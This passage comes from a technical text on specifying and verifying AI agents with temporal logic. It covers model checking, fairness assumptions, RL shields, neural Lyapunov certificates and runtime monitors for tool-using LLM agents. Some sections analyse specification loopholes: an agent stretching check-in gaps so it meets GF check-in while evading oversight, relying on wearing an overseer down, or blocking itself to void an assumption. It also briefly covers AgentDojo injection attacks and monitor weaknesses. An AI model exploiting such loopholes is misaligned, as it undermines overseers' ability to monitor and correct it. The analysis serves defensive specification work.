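A response property can be checked automatically if the system has a finite model. Suppose that the agent at the waterworks has four states:

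| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| REPORT: it sends a report | CALL |
| CALL: it asks a sensor for data | READING, TIMEOUT |
| TIMEOUT: no data arrived | CALL |
| READING: data arrived | REPORT |

The agent starts in REPORT, and the requirement is GF report. A run violates it if, after some step, the run never visits REPORT again. Since only three other states exist, such a run must eventually repeat one of them, which forms a cycle without REPORT. Conversely, if the agent can reach a cycle without REPORT, it can follow that cycle forever. The requirement therefore fails if and only if the model has a reachable cycle on which "report" never holds. This model has such a cycle, because the agent can alternate between CALL and TIMEOUT.

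Model checkers extend this search to every LTL formula using Büchi automata, the machines that accept a run if they pass through an accepting state infinitely often. The procedure has four steps:

1. Negate the requirement. For GF report, the negation is FG ¬report.
2. Translate the negation into a Büchi automaton. For FG ¬report, two states are enough. The automaton starts in a state that allows anything, and at any step it may jump to an accepting state that allows only steps without a report.
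3. Run the model and the automaton side by side, so that each combined state is a pair such as (CALL, accepting).
4. Search for a reachable cycle that contains an accepting state.

In the example, the search finds the cycle between (CALL, accepting) and (TIMEOUT, accepting). FG ¬report has no deterministic Büchi automaton, but a nondeterministic one is enough here because the search needs to find only one jump that leads to an accepting cycle. For the response property, the automaton jumps when it reads a request without a response at the same step, and it can stay in the accepting state only while no response comes.

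If the search finds a cycle, the model checker returns a counterexample made up of a path to the cycle and the cycle itself, which together describe an endless run in a few lines. If the search finds no cycle, the requirement holds on every run of the model.

In the life cycle that Allegrini and colleagues define, a sub-task can similarly go from IN PROGRESS to FAILED, RETRY SCHEDULED and DISPATCHING, then back to IN PROGRESS. They mention that retries can run out, but only TL1 of the 14 formulas rules out a sub-task repeating this cycle forever.

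### Fairness assumptions

The waterworks counterexample requires the sensor to fail on every future call. Anyone who considers this unrealistic can exclude the run with a fairness assumption, commonly either weak or strong. Under weak fairness, an event happens infinitely often if it is possible at every step from some point on. Strong fairness guarantees the same result even if the event is only possible infinitely often.

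Weak fairness does not help in this example. Data can arrive only right after CALL, and the run keeps leaving CALL for TIMEOUT, so the arrival of data is never possible at every step. Strong fairness gives

GF call → GF reading,

a reactivity formula like the earlier GF request → GF answer. Every run of the model passes through CALL infinitely often, because all other states lead back to it within two steps. Under the assumption, the agent therefore gets readings infinitely often, and a report follows each of them. GF report now holds on every fair run, and the cycle between CALL and TIMEOUT is the only way to violate it.

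The proof applies only where strong fairness holds. Strong fairness is a reasonable assumption for a sensor on an unreliable radio link. If every attempt has at least a 1% chance of success, whatever happened before, the probability of endless failure is zero. The assumption is not reasonable when the cause of the failure persists, as with an expired password or a request for a record that no longer exists, because an agent can then repeat the same call with the same arguments forever without succeeding.

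The agent may also cause the failures itself. Suppose the sensor blocks any client that calls too often, and each retry extends the block. The requirement with its assumption is (GF call → GF reading) → GF report. An agent that keeps itself blocked by retrying makes the assumption false, so it satisfies the formula without reporting. The same loophole exists in GR(1), a widely used fragment of LTL in which "infinitely often" assumptions about the environment imply "infinitely often" guarantees by the system. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses such specifications for shields and repairs them.

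Strong fairness can be the wrong assumption to make about people. For an overseer who must approve an action, it means that if the agent asks infinitely often, the overseer agrees infinitely often. A proof based on this would rely on the agent wearing the overseer down. The requirement should count a refusal as an answer and specify what the agent does if no answer comes, since overseers go on holiday and change jobs. In many cases the agent can leave things as they are and report that the question is still open.

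Assumptions about other agents can become circular. Allegrini and colleagues describe a deadlock in which agent A delegates a task to agent B, which delegates it back to A. Suppose a designer has proved that each agent answers every request if the other does. This does not imply that either agent ever answers. If both wait forever, neither condition is met, so both conditional statements are still true. To break the circle, one agent must answer within some finite time whatever the other does.

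A timeout can provide this. The fairness properties HP13 and HP14, from Allegrini and colleagues, require that every call to another agent or tool eventually gets a response, and their explanation counts a failure such as a timeout as a response. Under that reading, the host agent can enforce both properties with its own clock, even if a hostile agent never answers. But the description of HP14 also requires that calls to tools eventually succeed, which no clock can enforce.

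The language model inside the agent raises the same question. HP2 requires the host agent to eventually work out what the user wants, which depends on what the language model writes. A model checker has no finite description of a language model, so designers usually let it write anything at each step. The checker then finds runs in which the language model never gives a usable answer. To exclude these runs, the designer must either assume that the language model is fair, even though it is the component being examined, or add ordinary code that takes over after a fixed number of attempts.

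### Shields for learned policies

A shield can make an agent keep returning to a task even if the agent wasn't trained to do so. *Follow the STARs*, by Anand and colleagues, applies shields to reinforcement learning policies that give each available action a probability. For example, if a robot's policy has learned only to collect rewards, the shield can adjust these probabilities during the run so that the robot also keeps visiting a charging station.

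In their original form, the strategy templates that MENTOR later adapted place three kinds of conditions on actions:

- The run never uses an unsafe action.
- It uses a co-live action only finitely often, which is the convergence requirement FG ¬a for an action a.
- If it visits the starting states of a live group infinitely often, it also uses actions from that group infinitely often. As a formula, this is GF start → GF group.

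For the charging station, the live groups contain moves that bring the robot closer to it. If the robot instead had to settle in one room for good, moves out of that room would be co-live. The algorithm that computes the template needs a finite graph of the possible moves, but not their probabilities or the rewards. Every policy that follows the template satisfies the requirement, so the shield only has to keep the robot following the template.

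It does this by counting. Let μ be the probability that the policy gives to an action. The shield changes μ as follows:

- For an unsafe action, the new value is 0.
- For a co-live action that the robot has already used n times, it is μ − γn, or 0 if this is negative.
- For an action in a live group, it is μ + γn, where n counts the visits to the group's starting states since the robot last used the group.

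The shield then rescales the values to sum to 1, removes every action whose probability is at most a small threshold θ, and rescales again. The enforcement parameter γ controls how strongly the shield intervenes. A user can change γ during the run, for instance to send the robot to the charging station sooner when its battery is low.

Suppose that at a junction the policy has a 90% probability of staying near the rewards and a 10% probability of heading for the charging station. Let the boost per visit, γ, be 0.1 and the threshold, θ, be 0.05. After ten visits to the junction without a turn towards the station, the probability of that turn is (0.1 + 1) / 2 = 55%. After 170 such visits, the probability of staying would be 0.9 / 18 = 5%, so the shield removes this option and the robot has to turn. MENTOR's token shield uses the same growing boost but has no threshold, so the probability of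 the required step never reaches 100%. With the threshold, the number of visits without the required move can never exceed (1/θ − 1)/γ, or 190 here, whatever probabilities the policy assigns. This bound applies to requirements whose templates have no co-live actions.

Templates for several requirements can often be combined, so a user can add a second place to visit while the robot is running. If a motor fails permanently, the shield treats the affected moves as unsafe. Either change works only if the robot can still satisfy all the requirements from where it is.

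### What the shield costs and what it adds

Each trip to the charging station takes time away from collecting rewards. Anand and colleagues prove that if the robot can get from every state to every other, then for any ε > 0, some setting of γ and θ keeps the average reward within ε of what the policy earned without a shield. Keeping the reward this close means the robot visits the station less often.

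They also point out that under the same condition, the robot may not need a shield to satisfy the formula. If the policy gives every action a positive probability, however small, the robot visits the station infinitely often with probability 1 just by wandering there, and the shield only makes those visits more frequent.

The main experiment therefore measured frequency. Anand and colleagues generated 383 square grids with random walls and between 5 and 13 cells per side. In 189 of them, the rewards were far from the region the robot had to keep visiting, and in 194 they were close. For each grid, they first trained a policy to maximise the average reward without regard to the region. They then let the robot take 100,000 steps with the shield and another 100,000 with a simpler method that only made the policy more random.

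The plotted curves show that, among runs whose average reward was equally close to the best possible, the shielded robots visited the region much more often. Under the more random policy, visits stayed very rare because the robots explored the whole grid and reached the region only by accident. Raising γ increased visits and lowered the reward, and both effects were stronger when the rewards were far from the region. Anand and colleagues did not compare their shield with the two most similar earlier ones, whose software they could not access.

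According to one of their theorems, the shield can achieve any visit frequency up to 1 with suitable settings. As printed, the theorem cannot be true on every map, because on some maps the robot has to leave the region after each visit.

Anand and colleagues also tried the shield on two standard reinforcement learning benchmarks. In Overcooked-AI, a cooperative cooking game, the shield made the agents keep producing soups that met an extra recipe requirement. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft had learned to land safely anywhere, and the shield had to bring it down on a pad whose position changed from run to run. Anand and colleagues had no exact finite model of the spacecraft, so they used a crude grid on which every thrust moves it by one cell. With a well-chosen γ, the spacecraft landed quickly and safely on the pad in 87% of 200 simulations. The proof does not cover this case, because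 the spacecraft's motion in the simulator differs from its motion on the grid. Landing on the pad is also closer to an "eventually" requirement, and counts as "infinitely often" only because the spacecraft stays where it has landed.

### Growing gaps

GF p is a weak requirement, since even a randomly wandering robot can satisfy it. An agent that checks in with its overseer on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on satisfies GF check-in, because there is always another check-in to come. It checks in nine times in the first year, but after day 256 the next check-ins are on days 512 and 1,024, and the gaps keep growing without limit.

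Response properties have the same weakness. A help desk that answers its first request after one day, the second after two and the third after four still meets the requirement that every request eventually gets an answer.

Such schedules can arise without bad intent. Programmers often make software double its waiting time after each failed attempt, to avoid overloading a struggling service. If they set no maximum wait, a monitoring agent with a poor connection will check in on roughly the schedule above. An agent that rereads its entire log before each report also takes longer every time.

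Optimisation can produce growing gaps too. Suppose each check-in takes one day that the agent would otherwise spend on rewarded work. If it checks in every 100 days, it loses 1% of its working days, and any longer fixed interval loses less. With the doubling schedule, it has lost 11 of the first 1,024 days, about 1.1%, and 21 of the first 1,048,576 days, about 0.002%. The share approaches zero, so the long-run average reward is the same as if the agent never checked in. An agent that maximises this average, subject only to GF check-in, therefore has no reason to keep the gaps short. The formula permits the growing gaps, although a person would call them a way of evading oversight.

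If the requirement holds in a finite model without a fairness assumption, there is a limit on the gaps between check-ins. Suppose a model has 50 states in which the agent does not check in. A stretch of 51 steps without a check-in would pass through one of them twice, forming a cycle that the agent could repeat forever, and the requirement would fail. If the cycle search finds no such cycle, no gap can contain more than 50 steps. This argument does not apply to the doubling schedule, because the agent needs a counter that grows without limit. A real computer has finite memory, but even a 64-bit counter has so many states that the resulting limit is useless.

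Fairness assumptions remove even this limit. In the four-state model, the sensor could time out once before the first reading, twice before the second, four times before the third, and so on. This run is fair, because readings keep arriving, and it satisfies GF report, but the overseer waits longer and longer for each report. To limit the wait, a designer has to write a maximum gap into the requirement, which turns it into a safety property.

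## Eventually always: agents that must settle into correct behaviour

An agent that satisfies GF p may fail p in between for ever. Some requirements are stricter and demand that failures come to an end. Their basic formula is FG p: from some step on, p holds at every step. Plain FG p is missing from the catalogue of common specification patterns, but it is easy to find uses for it among agents:

- A coding agent repairs a program. Tests may fail while it works, but at some point all of them pass and keep passing: FG tests_pass.
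- A group of agents has to agree on a time for a meeting and keep to it: FG agree.
- After a stop command, an agent becomes inactive and stays inactive: G(stop → FG inactive).

If "agree" means that all agents currently propose the same time, the group can satisfy the second formula while switching together between Monday and Tuesday forever. To require the group to settle on one time, the formula has to be FG(agree ∧ unchanged), where "unchanged" means that no agent has changed its proposal since the previous step.

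### The stop command

The third formula resembles the response property G(request → F response), which belongs to the recurrence class. It is nevertheless a persistence property, because it is equivalent to

G ¬stop ∨ FG inactive,

or "no stop ever comes, or the agent is inactive for ever from some step on".

The formula G(stop → FG inactive) is equivalent to G ¬stop ∨ FG inactive because FG inactive has the same truth value at every step of a run. For example, if the agent is inactive from step 50 on, FG inactive is true at steps 0, 50 and 1,000. If a run satisfies the first formula, then either no stop comes and G ¬stop is true, or a stop comes at some step i, where FG inactive is true, and it is therefore true at step 0. Conversely, a run without a stop satisfies the first formula trivially, and if FG inactive is true at step 0, it is true at every step at which a stop comes, so the first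 formula is satisfied again.

G ¬stop is a safety property, so it is also a persistence property. Manna and Pnueli prove that the union of two persistence properties is also a persistence property.

The second version of the formula makes its gaps easier to see. The formula doesn't relate when the stop command is given to when the agent becomes inactive, so an agent that keeps working for a year after the command can still comply. A run also violates the formula if the owner switches the agent back on after a stop and it then works forever.

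A safety property such as G(stop → X(inactive W restart)) is a better choice for an emergency stop. It requires the agent to be inactive from the next step until a restart, if one comes. The persistence version suits an agent that needs an unknown amount of time to stop, for instance because it has to finish a half-written database change.

### A region that no run leaves

A proof of FG p can combine the two tools from the earlier sections, the invariant and the ranking function. It needs a set of states, here called the region, and a ranking function r that measures the distance to it. Three conditions have to hold:

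1. p is true in every state of the region.
2. Every step from a state in the region leads to a state in the region.
3. Every step from a state outside the region either enters it or lowers r by at least 1.

If r is 12 at the start, the run enters the region within 13 steps and never leaves it.

For the coding agent, r could be the number of failing tests, and the region could be all versions of the program with no failing tests. Suppose the agent keeps a change only if it lowers r. Then r never rises, and once it is zero the agent makes no further changes. Discarded changes leave r the same, so condition 3 also requires a limit on how many of them can occur in a row. Condition 2 also covers the environment's steps, so if a library update can break a test after the agent has finished, the region isn't closed and the proof fails.

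The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra used the same idea in 1974 to define self-stabilisation. A self-stabilising system reaches correct behaviour from any starting state and then maintains it. It therefore recovers from any temporary fault, because the system can start from whatever state the fault leaves it in.

His best-known example is a ring of machines that take turns, say at using a printer. In a ring of three, machines A, B and C each store a number from 0 to 2, and one machine moves at a time:

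- A has a turn if its number equals C's. When A moves, it adds 1 to its number, going from 2 back to 0.
- B has a turn if its number differs from A's. When B moves, it copies A's number.
- C has a turn if its number differs from B's. When C moves, it copies B's number.

When the numbers are 0, 0, 0, only A has a turn. A's move changes them to 1, 0, 0. Then only B has a turn, then only C, then A again. At least one machine always has a turn, because if neither B nor C has one, all three numbers are equal and A has one.

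Suppose a fault changes the numbers to 0, 2, 0. All three machines now have a turn. If A moves first, the numbers become 1, 2, 0, and B and C have turns. If B moves next, they become 1, 1, 0, and only C has a turn. The region is the set of states where exactly one machine has a turn, and the measure is the count of machines that have one. In a ring of three, every move outside the region lowers this count. In larger rings the count can stay the same for several moves, so the proof needs a finer measure.

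### Lyapunov functions

Engineers who design controllers for physical systems use a similar measure called a Lyapunov function, a function of the system's state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) treats Lyapunov functions, ranking functions and invariants as certificates, which are functions that prove a temporal requirement if they meet the conditions of a proof rule.

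A ranking function with whole-number values can fall only finitely often before it reaches zero, whereas a Lyapunov function V can take the values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on without ever reaching zero. The system then approaches its target but never reaches it, so FG at_target is false. FG near_target is still true for any fixed distance that counts as "near". V could also fall from 1.5 to 1.25 to 1.125 and so on, and never get below 1. One way to rule out this second case is to show that, outside the near zone, V falls by at least some fixed amount at every step.

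Neural networks can now supply both the controller and its certificate. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train both for systems with known equations of motion. They first train the controller to imitate a classical one, then train the network for V so that V decreases along the resulting motion. Finally, they train both networks together on states where V still fails to decrease.

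Training on examples doesn't guarantee anything about the states in between, so a solver checks the result. It divides the state space into cells and computes, for each cell, an upper bound on the change in V over one step. If every bound is negative, V falls throughout the checked area, and because there are finitely many cells, it falls by at least a fixed amount each step.

The system could still leave the checked area, and nothing is known about V outside it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore find c\*, the lowest value of V in the zone just outside the area that a single step could reach. A state inside the area with V below c\* cannot step outside, since V would have to rise to at least c\*. The states inside the area with V below a value slightly under c\* form a region that the system never leaves.

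They tested six kinds of function for V on an inverted pendulum and on a vehicle that has to follow a circular path, with five training runs for each kind on each system. In 59 of the 60 runs, they verified the training area within 15 minutes. The table compares their best neural design, PLNet, with a plain quadratic function. The sizes are areas in the state space, averaged over the five runs. "Expanded" means the solver then checked states beyond the training area.

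| System | Function V | Certified region | Expanded region | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PLNet | 132.3 | 820.7 | 259 |
| Pendulum | quadratic | 60.5 | 323.8 | 159 |
| Vehicle | PLNet | 13.6 | 24.2 | 156 |
| Vehicle | quadratic | 12.1 | 55.8 | 73 |

The neural function did much better on the pendulum, but on the vehicle the quadratic function ended up with a region more than twice as large in half the time. Before the expansion, PLNet's certified region covered about 23% of the training area for the pendulum and 38% for the vehicle. The system may or may not settle from the remaining states.

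The proof also leaves out a small zone around the target, where V changes too little for the solver to confirm that it falls. Ledesma Martin and Pauli say that, under some further conditions, the result can show that the system ends up close to the target and stays there. It does not show that the system converges to the target itself. Both test systems are also very small, each with a state described by two numbers.

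### Neural agents with memory

These controllers act alone, observe the full state and have no memory. Many learned agents observe only part of their surroundings and keep a memory between steps, often in a recurrent neural network, which feeds some of its output back into itself. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) identifies policies with memory and groups of agents as the two settings that most clearly show the limits of current methods. Most methods for recurrent policies check only a fixed number of steps ahead. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that earlier approaches either rely on strong assumptions or scale badly.

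*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) is the most general attempt at both settings. Its framework accepts every LTL formula, including "reach the target and stay there".

In their model, the environment has a state x, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. At each step, every agent receives an observation of x, and its network turns the observation and the agent's memory into an action and a new memory. The environment then moves to a new state. The same state and actions may lead to any of a set of next states, for instance because of wind, and the starting state may also be any member of a set. The model assigns no probabilities within these sets, so a formula has to hold on every possible run, even one where the wind always blows from the worst direction.

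Propositions are linear inequalities in x, such as "the cart is at most 1 unit from the centre". The agents and the environment must also be piecewise linear, meaning that finitely many straight pieces describe their behaviour. Networks built from ReLU, a function that returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise, meet this condition. The test environments contain sines and cosines, which Hosseini and colleagues replaced with piecewise linear approximations. Their results hold for the approximated environments but may not hold exactly for the originals.

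### From networks to constraints

To check a condition at step t, the method defines variables for all states and memories from step 0 to step t, and constraints linking each step to the next. A yes-or-no variable for each ReLU records which of its two pieces applies. A solver for mixed-integer linear programming then searches for values that satisfy the constraints and violate the condition. This check is exact, but the search can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables.

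A cheaper method, bound propagation, carries only a lower and an upper limit for each number from step to step. An example by Hosseini and colleagues shows what it loses. A small network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1 and free to change at every step. Its memory z starts at 0 and changes as follows:

new z = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z).

The first inner term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2. Based on these limits alone, z could grow by 1 at every step, so its upper limits after one, two and three steps are 1, 2 and 3. Bound propagation can therefore prove that z is at most 2 after two steps, but not after three. z actually stays at 0, because x₂ − x₁ is never greater than x₁ + x₂. The exact solver can use this because its constraints record that both terms depend on the same inputs.

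Hosseini and colleagues combine the two. They try bound propagation first. If it fails, they use the bounds it computed to fix as many of the yes-or-no variables as possible before starting the solver.

### Runs without a time limit

This method can decide any formula about a fixed number of steps. Without a time limit, no algorithm can decide every case. The full version of *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* derives this from the ability of recurrent networks to simulate any computer program, which makes even "the output eventually exceeds c" undecidable. The framework therefore uses three partial methods, each of which may return "unknown".

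Checking the first k steps of an agent's runs refutes G p if p fails at any of those steps in any run, and proves F p if every run reaches p within those steps.

The search for a loop is the same as the cycle search in the waterworks example, except that the agents' memories must also repeat. A run refutes F p if p never holds before or during the loop. A single step inside the loop where p doesn't hold is enough to refute FG p.

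The algorithm for this search has a mistake as printed. It reports a loop whenever a state is possible at two different steps, even if different runs reach it at those steps. For example, suppose a counter starts at 1 or 2 and falls by 1 at every step. The value 1 is possible at step 0, and also at step 1 if the counter started at 2. The algorithm would report a loop, which would mean that the counter may never reach 0, although it always does so within two steps. The written definition of a loop is correct, because it requires one run to visit the same state twice.

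To prove G p, the method looks for a set of states that is an inductive invariant. It can build such a set from below by adding the states that the system can reach after one step, two steps and so on until nothing new appears. It can also work from above, starting with all conceivable states and memories and computing after each step the set of those the system could still be in, which can only shrink or stay the same.

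Hosseini and colleagues use the second variant to prove G p, but it could also prove convergence. If p is true in every state that remains after k steps, then p holds from step k onwards, whatever the starting state. This property is self-stabilisation in Dijkstra's sense, with a deadline of k steps.

### What the experiments covered

The tests used four simulated environments and a time limit of 10,000 seconds per check.

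| Environment | Requirement | Recurrent layers and units |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole: balance a pole on a cart | G (pole nearly upright, cart near the centre) | 1 × 16, 1 × 32, 2 × 16 |
| Pendulum: swing it upright | F (pendulum nearly upright) | 1 × 10, 1 × 20, 2 × 10 |
| Lunar Lander: land in the wind | lander nearly upright after exactly t steps, t = 1 to 10 | 2 × 32 |
| Simple Spread: 2 or 4 agents cover landmarks | GF and FG with time limits of 0 to 9 steps | 2 × 8 per agent |

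On Cart Pole, the method proved the requirement for the 2 × 16 network with each of four limits on the pole's angle, in 5 to 12 seconds. It refuted all four for the 1 × 16 network in under 3 seconds. For the 1 × 32 network, it proved the strictest limit in 41 seconds but timed out on two of the looser ones, although a proof for the strictest limit also holds for them.

Three of the four proofs for the 2 × 16 network are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the method. They rest on an invariant from above that the search found in its first round. If the description were accurate, the cart would have to be within 1 unit of the centre after at most one step, even if it started 4.8 units away. The program probably used a smaller set of states than the paper describes.

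The pendulum was harder to check. Each check of the 1 × 20 network took between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds, and checks of the 2 × 10 network hit the time limit for three of the four thresholds.

On Lunar Lander, a ten-step check took 396 to 553 seconds, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 seconds for the exact solver without bound propagation. The abstract claims an order-of-magnitude improvement over the best earlier method, but the speedup at ten steps is about fourfold. An older tool could not get beyond five steps.

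Hosseini and colleagues tested convergence only in Simple Spread. They required the first agent to come within a distance of 0.1 of a landmark and stay near one, from any starting position in a square. They checked F≤ᵗ G≤ᵗ near, which limits both operators to t steps, and G≤ᵗ F≤ᵗ near, the bounded version of "infinitely often". Checking time grew almost exponentially with t.

According to the paper, the convergence formula was true and the "infinitely often" formula was false. This is impossible, because any two stretches of t steps that begin within the first t steps overlap, so an agent that is near a landmark throughout one stretch is near a landmark at some point in every other. The most likely explanation is that the two labels are swapped, since the text and the formulas introduce the requirements in opposite orders. In that case, the agents failed the convergence test.

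Even a clear result would be weak evidence about FG near, because with t = 9 the formula covers only steps 0 to 18. An agent that passes could leave the landmark at step 19, and one that fails could settle there at step 30. A single step where p is false refutes G p, and a single step where p is true proves F p, but nothing that happens within a time limit can prove or refute FG p. The framework accepts the formula without a time limit, but the experiments don't test that version.

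### Settled but never secured

Every run of a system can satisfy FG p without p ever becoming certain. For example, an agent may rely on an outside tool whose maker may change it once, where p means that the agent's calls to the tool work.

| State | p | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| OLD: the tool is unchanged | true | OLD, BREAK |
| BREAK: the tool has changed and a call fails | false | NEW |
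| NEW: the agent has adapted | true | NEW |

The system starts in OLD. If the maker never changes the tool, p holds at every step. If the maker changes it at some point, p fails once and then holds forever. Every run therefore satisfies FG p.

Suppose somebody wants to wait until p is secured, meaning that p holds from then on whatever happens. This condition is written AG p in computation tree logic, the branching-time logic that Allegrini and colleagues use for most of their properties, and it is true only in NEW. The requirement that every run reaches a state where p is secured is AF AG p. It is false here because one run stays in OLD for ever, and at every step of that run the tool could still change.

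AF AG p implies FG p, but the converse does not hold. If every run reaches a state where AG p is true, p holds from that state on, so every run satisfies FG p.

The region-based proof method establishes the stronger formula, AF AG p, because p is guaranteed from every state in the region onward. It therefore cannot work for this system. NEW is the only state the region could contain, and no measure can keep falling while the system stays in OLD. Assuming weak fairness would help, because the change is possible at every step in OLD and would eventually have to happen. But there is no good reason to assume that every toolmaker eventually changes its product.

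A weaker rule proves FG p without that assumption. It needs a measure that never rises and falls with every step out of a state where p is false. Here, OLD and BREAK get the value 1 and NEW gets 0. A run that starts with a value of 12 is in a state where p is false at most 12 times, but the last of these may come at any time.

### Converging without being able to tell

Even if there is a moment when p is secured, the agent may be unable to recognise it. In the ring of three machines, A compares its number only with C's, so it cannot distinguish 0, 0, 0, where only A has a turn, from 0, 2, 0, where all three machines do.

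E. Mark Gold studied a convergence requirement for learners in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). His learner receives one example after another from an unknown language and names a grammar after each. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, it always names the same correct grammar. The learner never has to announce that it has finished.

A simpler task shows the same effect. A learner sees the whole numbers from 1 to an unknown limit n, in any order and with repetitions, and each appears at least once. After each number, the learner must state the limit. If it always names the highest number it has seen so far, its answer is correct from the first appearance of n onward, so FG correct holds on every run.

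But the learner cannot know when this has happened. Suppose the highest number so far is 7 and the learner declares that 7 is the limit. The same numbers could have appeared if the limit were 8, with the first 8 still to come. A learner that must never declare a wrong limit can therefore never declare any limit. The same applies to the office assistant that learns where invoices belong from its user's corrections. It may have had its final correction a year ago, but neither it nor its user can be sure of that if the user could always have a preference that has not come up yet.

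Allowing more possible answers can also make convergence impossible. Suppose "no limit" may also be correct. An adversary shows the learner only 1s until it answers "1", then adds 2s until it answers "2", and so on. If at some stage the learner never gives the expected answer, it fails for that limit. If it always gives the expected answer, it sees every whole number and keeps changing its answer for ever, although "no limit" would be correct. Similarly, Gold proved that no learner can identify every finite language and also an infinite one from examples alone.

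### Failures before the last one

FG p places no restriction on what happens before the agent settles. A coding agent can delete the customer database a hundred times and still satisfy FG tests_pass, and an agent that pays the wrong supplier every day for ten years can still satisfy FG paid_correctly. A misfiled invoice and a lost database also count the same, as steps at which p is false.

Convergence is therefore a reasonable requirement only for failures that do little harm or can be reversed, and serious failures need their own always rule. For the coding agent, FG tests_pass could be combined with G ¬(deploy ∧ ¬tests_pass), so that tests may fail during development but never in a version that customers use.

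A designer can also limit failures by number ("at most five misfiled invoices") or by date ("none after the first month"). Both limits are safety properties, so a monitor can detect violations, but they exclude some agents that would have converged. If the numbers from 1 to 100 arrive in increasing order, the learner that names the highest number so far is wrong 99 times before it is right. A monitor that allowed only five mistakes would stop it at the sixth number.

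## What a finite log can show

Model checking requires a model of the agent, and proofs with ranking functions require a program. Developers who build on a language model often have only a log, a record of what the agent did up to some step. The four basic requirements concern runs that may never end, so a log may not be enough to decide whether the agent meets them.

### Assertions about tool calls

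A language model words its answers differently from run to run, which makes it hard to test an agent by comparing text. Sheffler (2025), in *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems*, checks the order of tool calls instead. Sheffler's Python package, Oroboro, lets developers write assertions in a style from chip design, where engineers run similar checks alongside a simulated circuit.

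The test system comes from a tutorial for Google's Agent Development Kit and has three agents. The Weather agent answers questions with the tool `get_weather`. The Weather agent also hands greetings to the Greeting agent, which calls `say_hello`, and farewells to the Farewell agent, which calls `say_goodbye`. Agents hand over control by calling a tool too. Oroboro counts one step each time an agent is about to call a tool, and six propositions record which call it is. Three are for transfers (`xferToGreeting`, `xferToFarewell`, `xferToWeather`) and three are for the other tools (`sayHello`, `sayGoodbye`, `getWeather`). Messages to and from the user do not count as steps.

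The first assertion is

```
te1 = xferToGreeting >> sayHello + xferToWeather
```

Python applies `+` before `>>`, so it is easiest to start on the right:

- `sayHello + xferToWeather` succeeds if an agent calls `say_hello` at this step and control passes to the Weather agent at the next.
- `a >> b` succeeds if a is false at this step, or if a is true and b succeeds starting at the next step.
- Oroboro tests the whole assertion at every step, which corresponds to the operator G.

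In LTL, the assertion is therefore

G(xferToGreeting → X(sayHello ∧ X xferToWeather)).

Every violation is complete within two steps after the transfer, so this is an always property. Other operators express alternatives and bounded repetition. None of the operators Sheffler lists allows an unlimited wait, so the language has no counterpart to F.

The second assertion, te2, applies the same requirement to farewells. The third, te3, requires that the next call after a transfer to the Weather agent be `get_weather` or a transfer to one of the other two agents.

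Sheffler ran the same conversation ten times in each of two set-ups. The user asks for a greeting and mentions wanting to know the weather, then asks about the weather in New York. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three agents, no assertion failed. Sheffler then replaced Claude with llama3.2, a model small enough to run on a laptop, in the Greeting and Farewell agents, and 3 of the 10 runs violated the required order.

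The paper prints one of these runs:

| Step | Call |
|---|---|
| 1 | transfer to the Greeting agent |
| 2 | `say_hello` |
| 3 | transfer to the Greeting agent |
| 4 | transfer to the Weather agent |
| 5 | `get_weather` |

At step 3, the Greeting agent transferred control to itself instead of the Weather agent and told the user that it had no access to current weather data. Oroboro counted this one wrong call as two violations of te1, because the transfer at step 1 had not led back to the Weather agent at step 3 and no `say_hello` had followed the transfer at step 3. The user still got the forecast after the second message, so a test of the final answer alone would have passed this run.

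A log may also show no violations because a requirement never applied. The conversation contains no farewell, so te2 probably never applied in any of the 20 runs. A log can end before a requirement is decided. In a correct run, the last call after the user's first message is the transfer to the Weather agent, and whether te3 is satisfied then depends on the next call. If the user leaves at this point, te3 is neither satisfied nor violated.

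### Events that the log leaves out

A monitor can only use what the log records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed old runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads. It used five general rules of the form "no risky action without earlier approval", such as G(delete → O approved).

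AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so "O approved" is false at every step and the rule reduces to G ¬delete. The monitor then reports every risky action, approved or not. For agents based on GPT-4o, it flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the runs without an attack. In the banking tasks, where customers and attackers both want to move money, the figures were 97.4% and 79.2%. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts.

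### True, false or not yet known

Even a log with every relevant event may leave a formula open. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore give a monitor three verdicts. For a formula and the finite beginning of a run, the verdict is

- true, if every endless continuation satisfies the formula,
- false, if no endless continuation satisfies it,
- not yet known, in all other cases.

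Under the rule (¬pay) U approved, the verdict is "not yet known" as long as the log contains neither a payment nor an approval. If a payment comes first, the verdict becomes "false", and if approval comes first, it becomes "true". Both of these verdicts are final, so the monitor can stop. A monitor with only "true" and "false" would have to count the undecided log as a success or a failure, and the next step could prove it wrong.

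The next table gives the verdicts for the four basic formulas, assuming that after any finite log, p could hold at every later step or at none.

| Formula | p at every step so far | p at some steps only | p at no step so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| G p | not yet known | false | false |
| F p | true | true | not yet known |
| GF p | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |
| FG p | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |

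A log can refute G p but never confirm it, and the reverse holds for F p. It can neither confirm nor refute GF p or FG p, because both are true if p holds at every step after the log ends and false if p holds at none of them. The same is true of the response property G(request → F response), because an unanswered request may be answered after the log ends, and a later request may never be answered.

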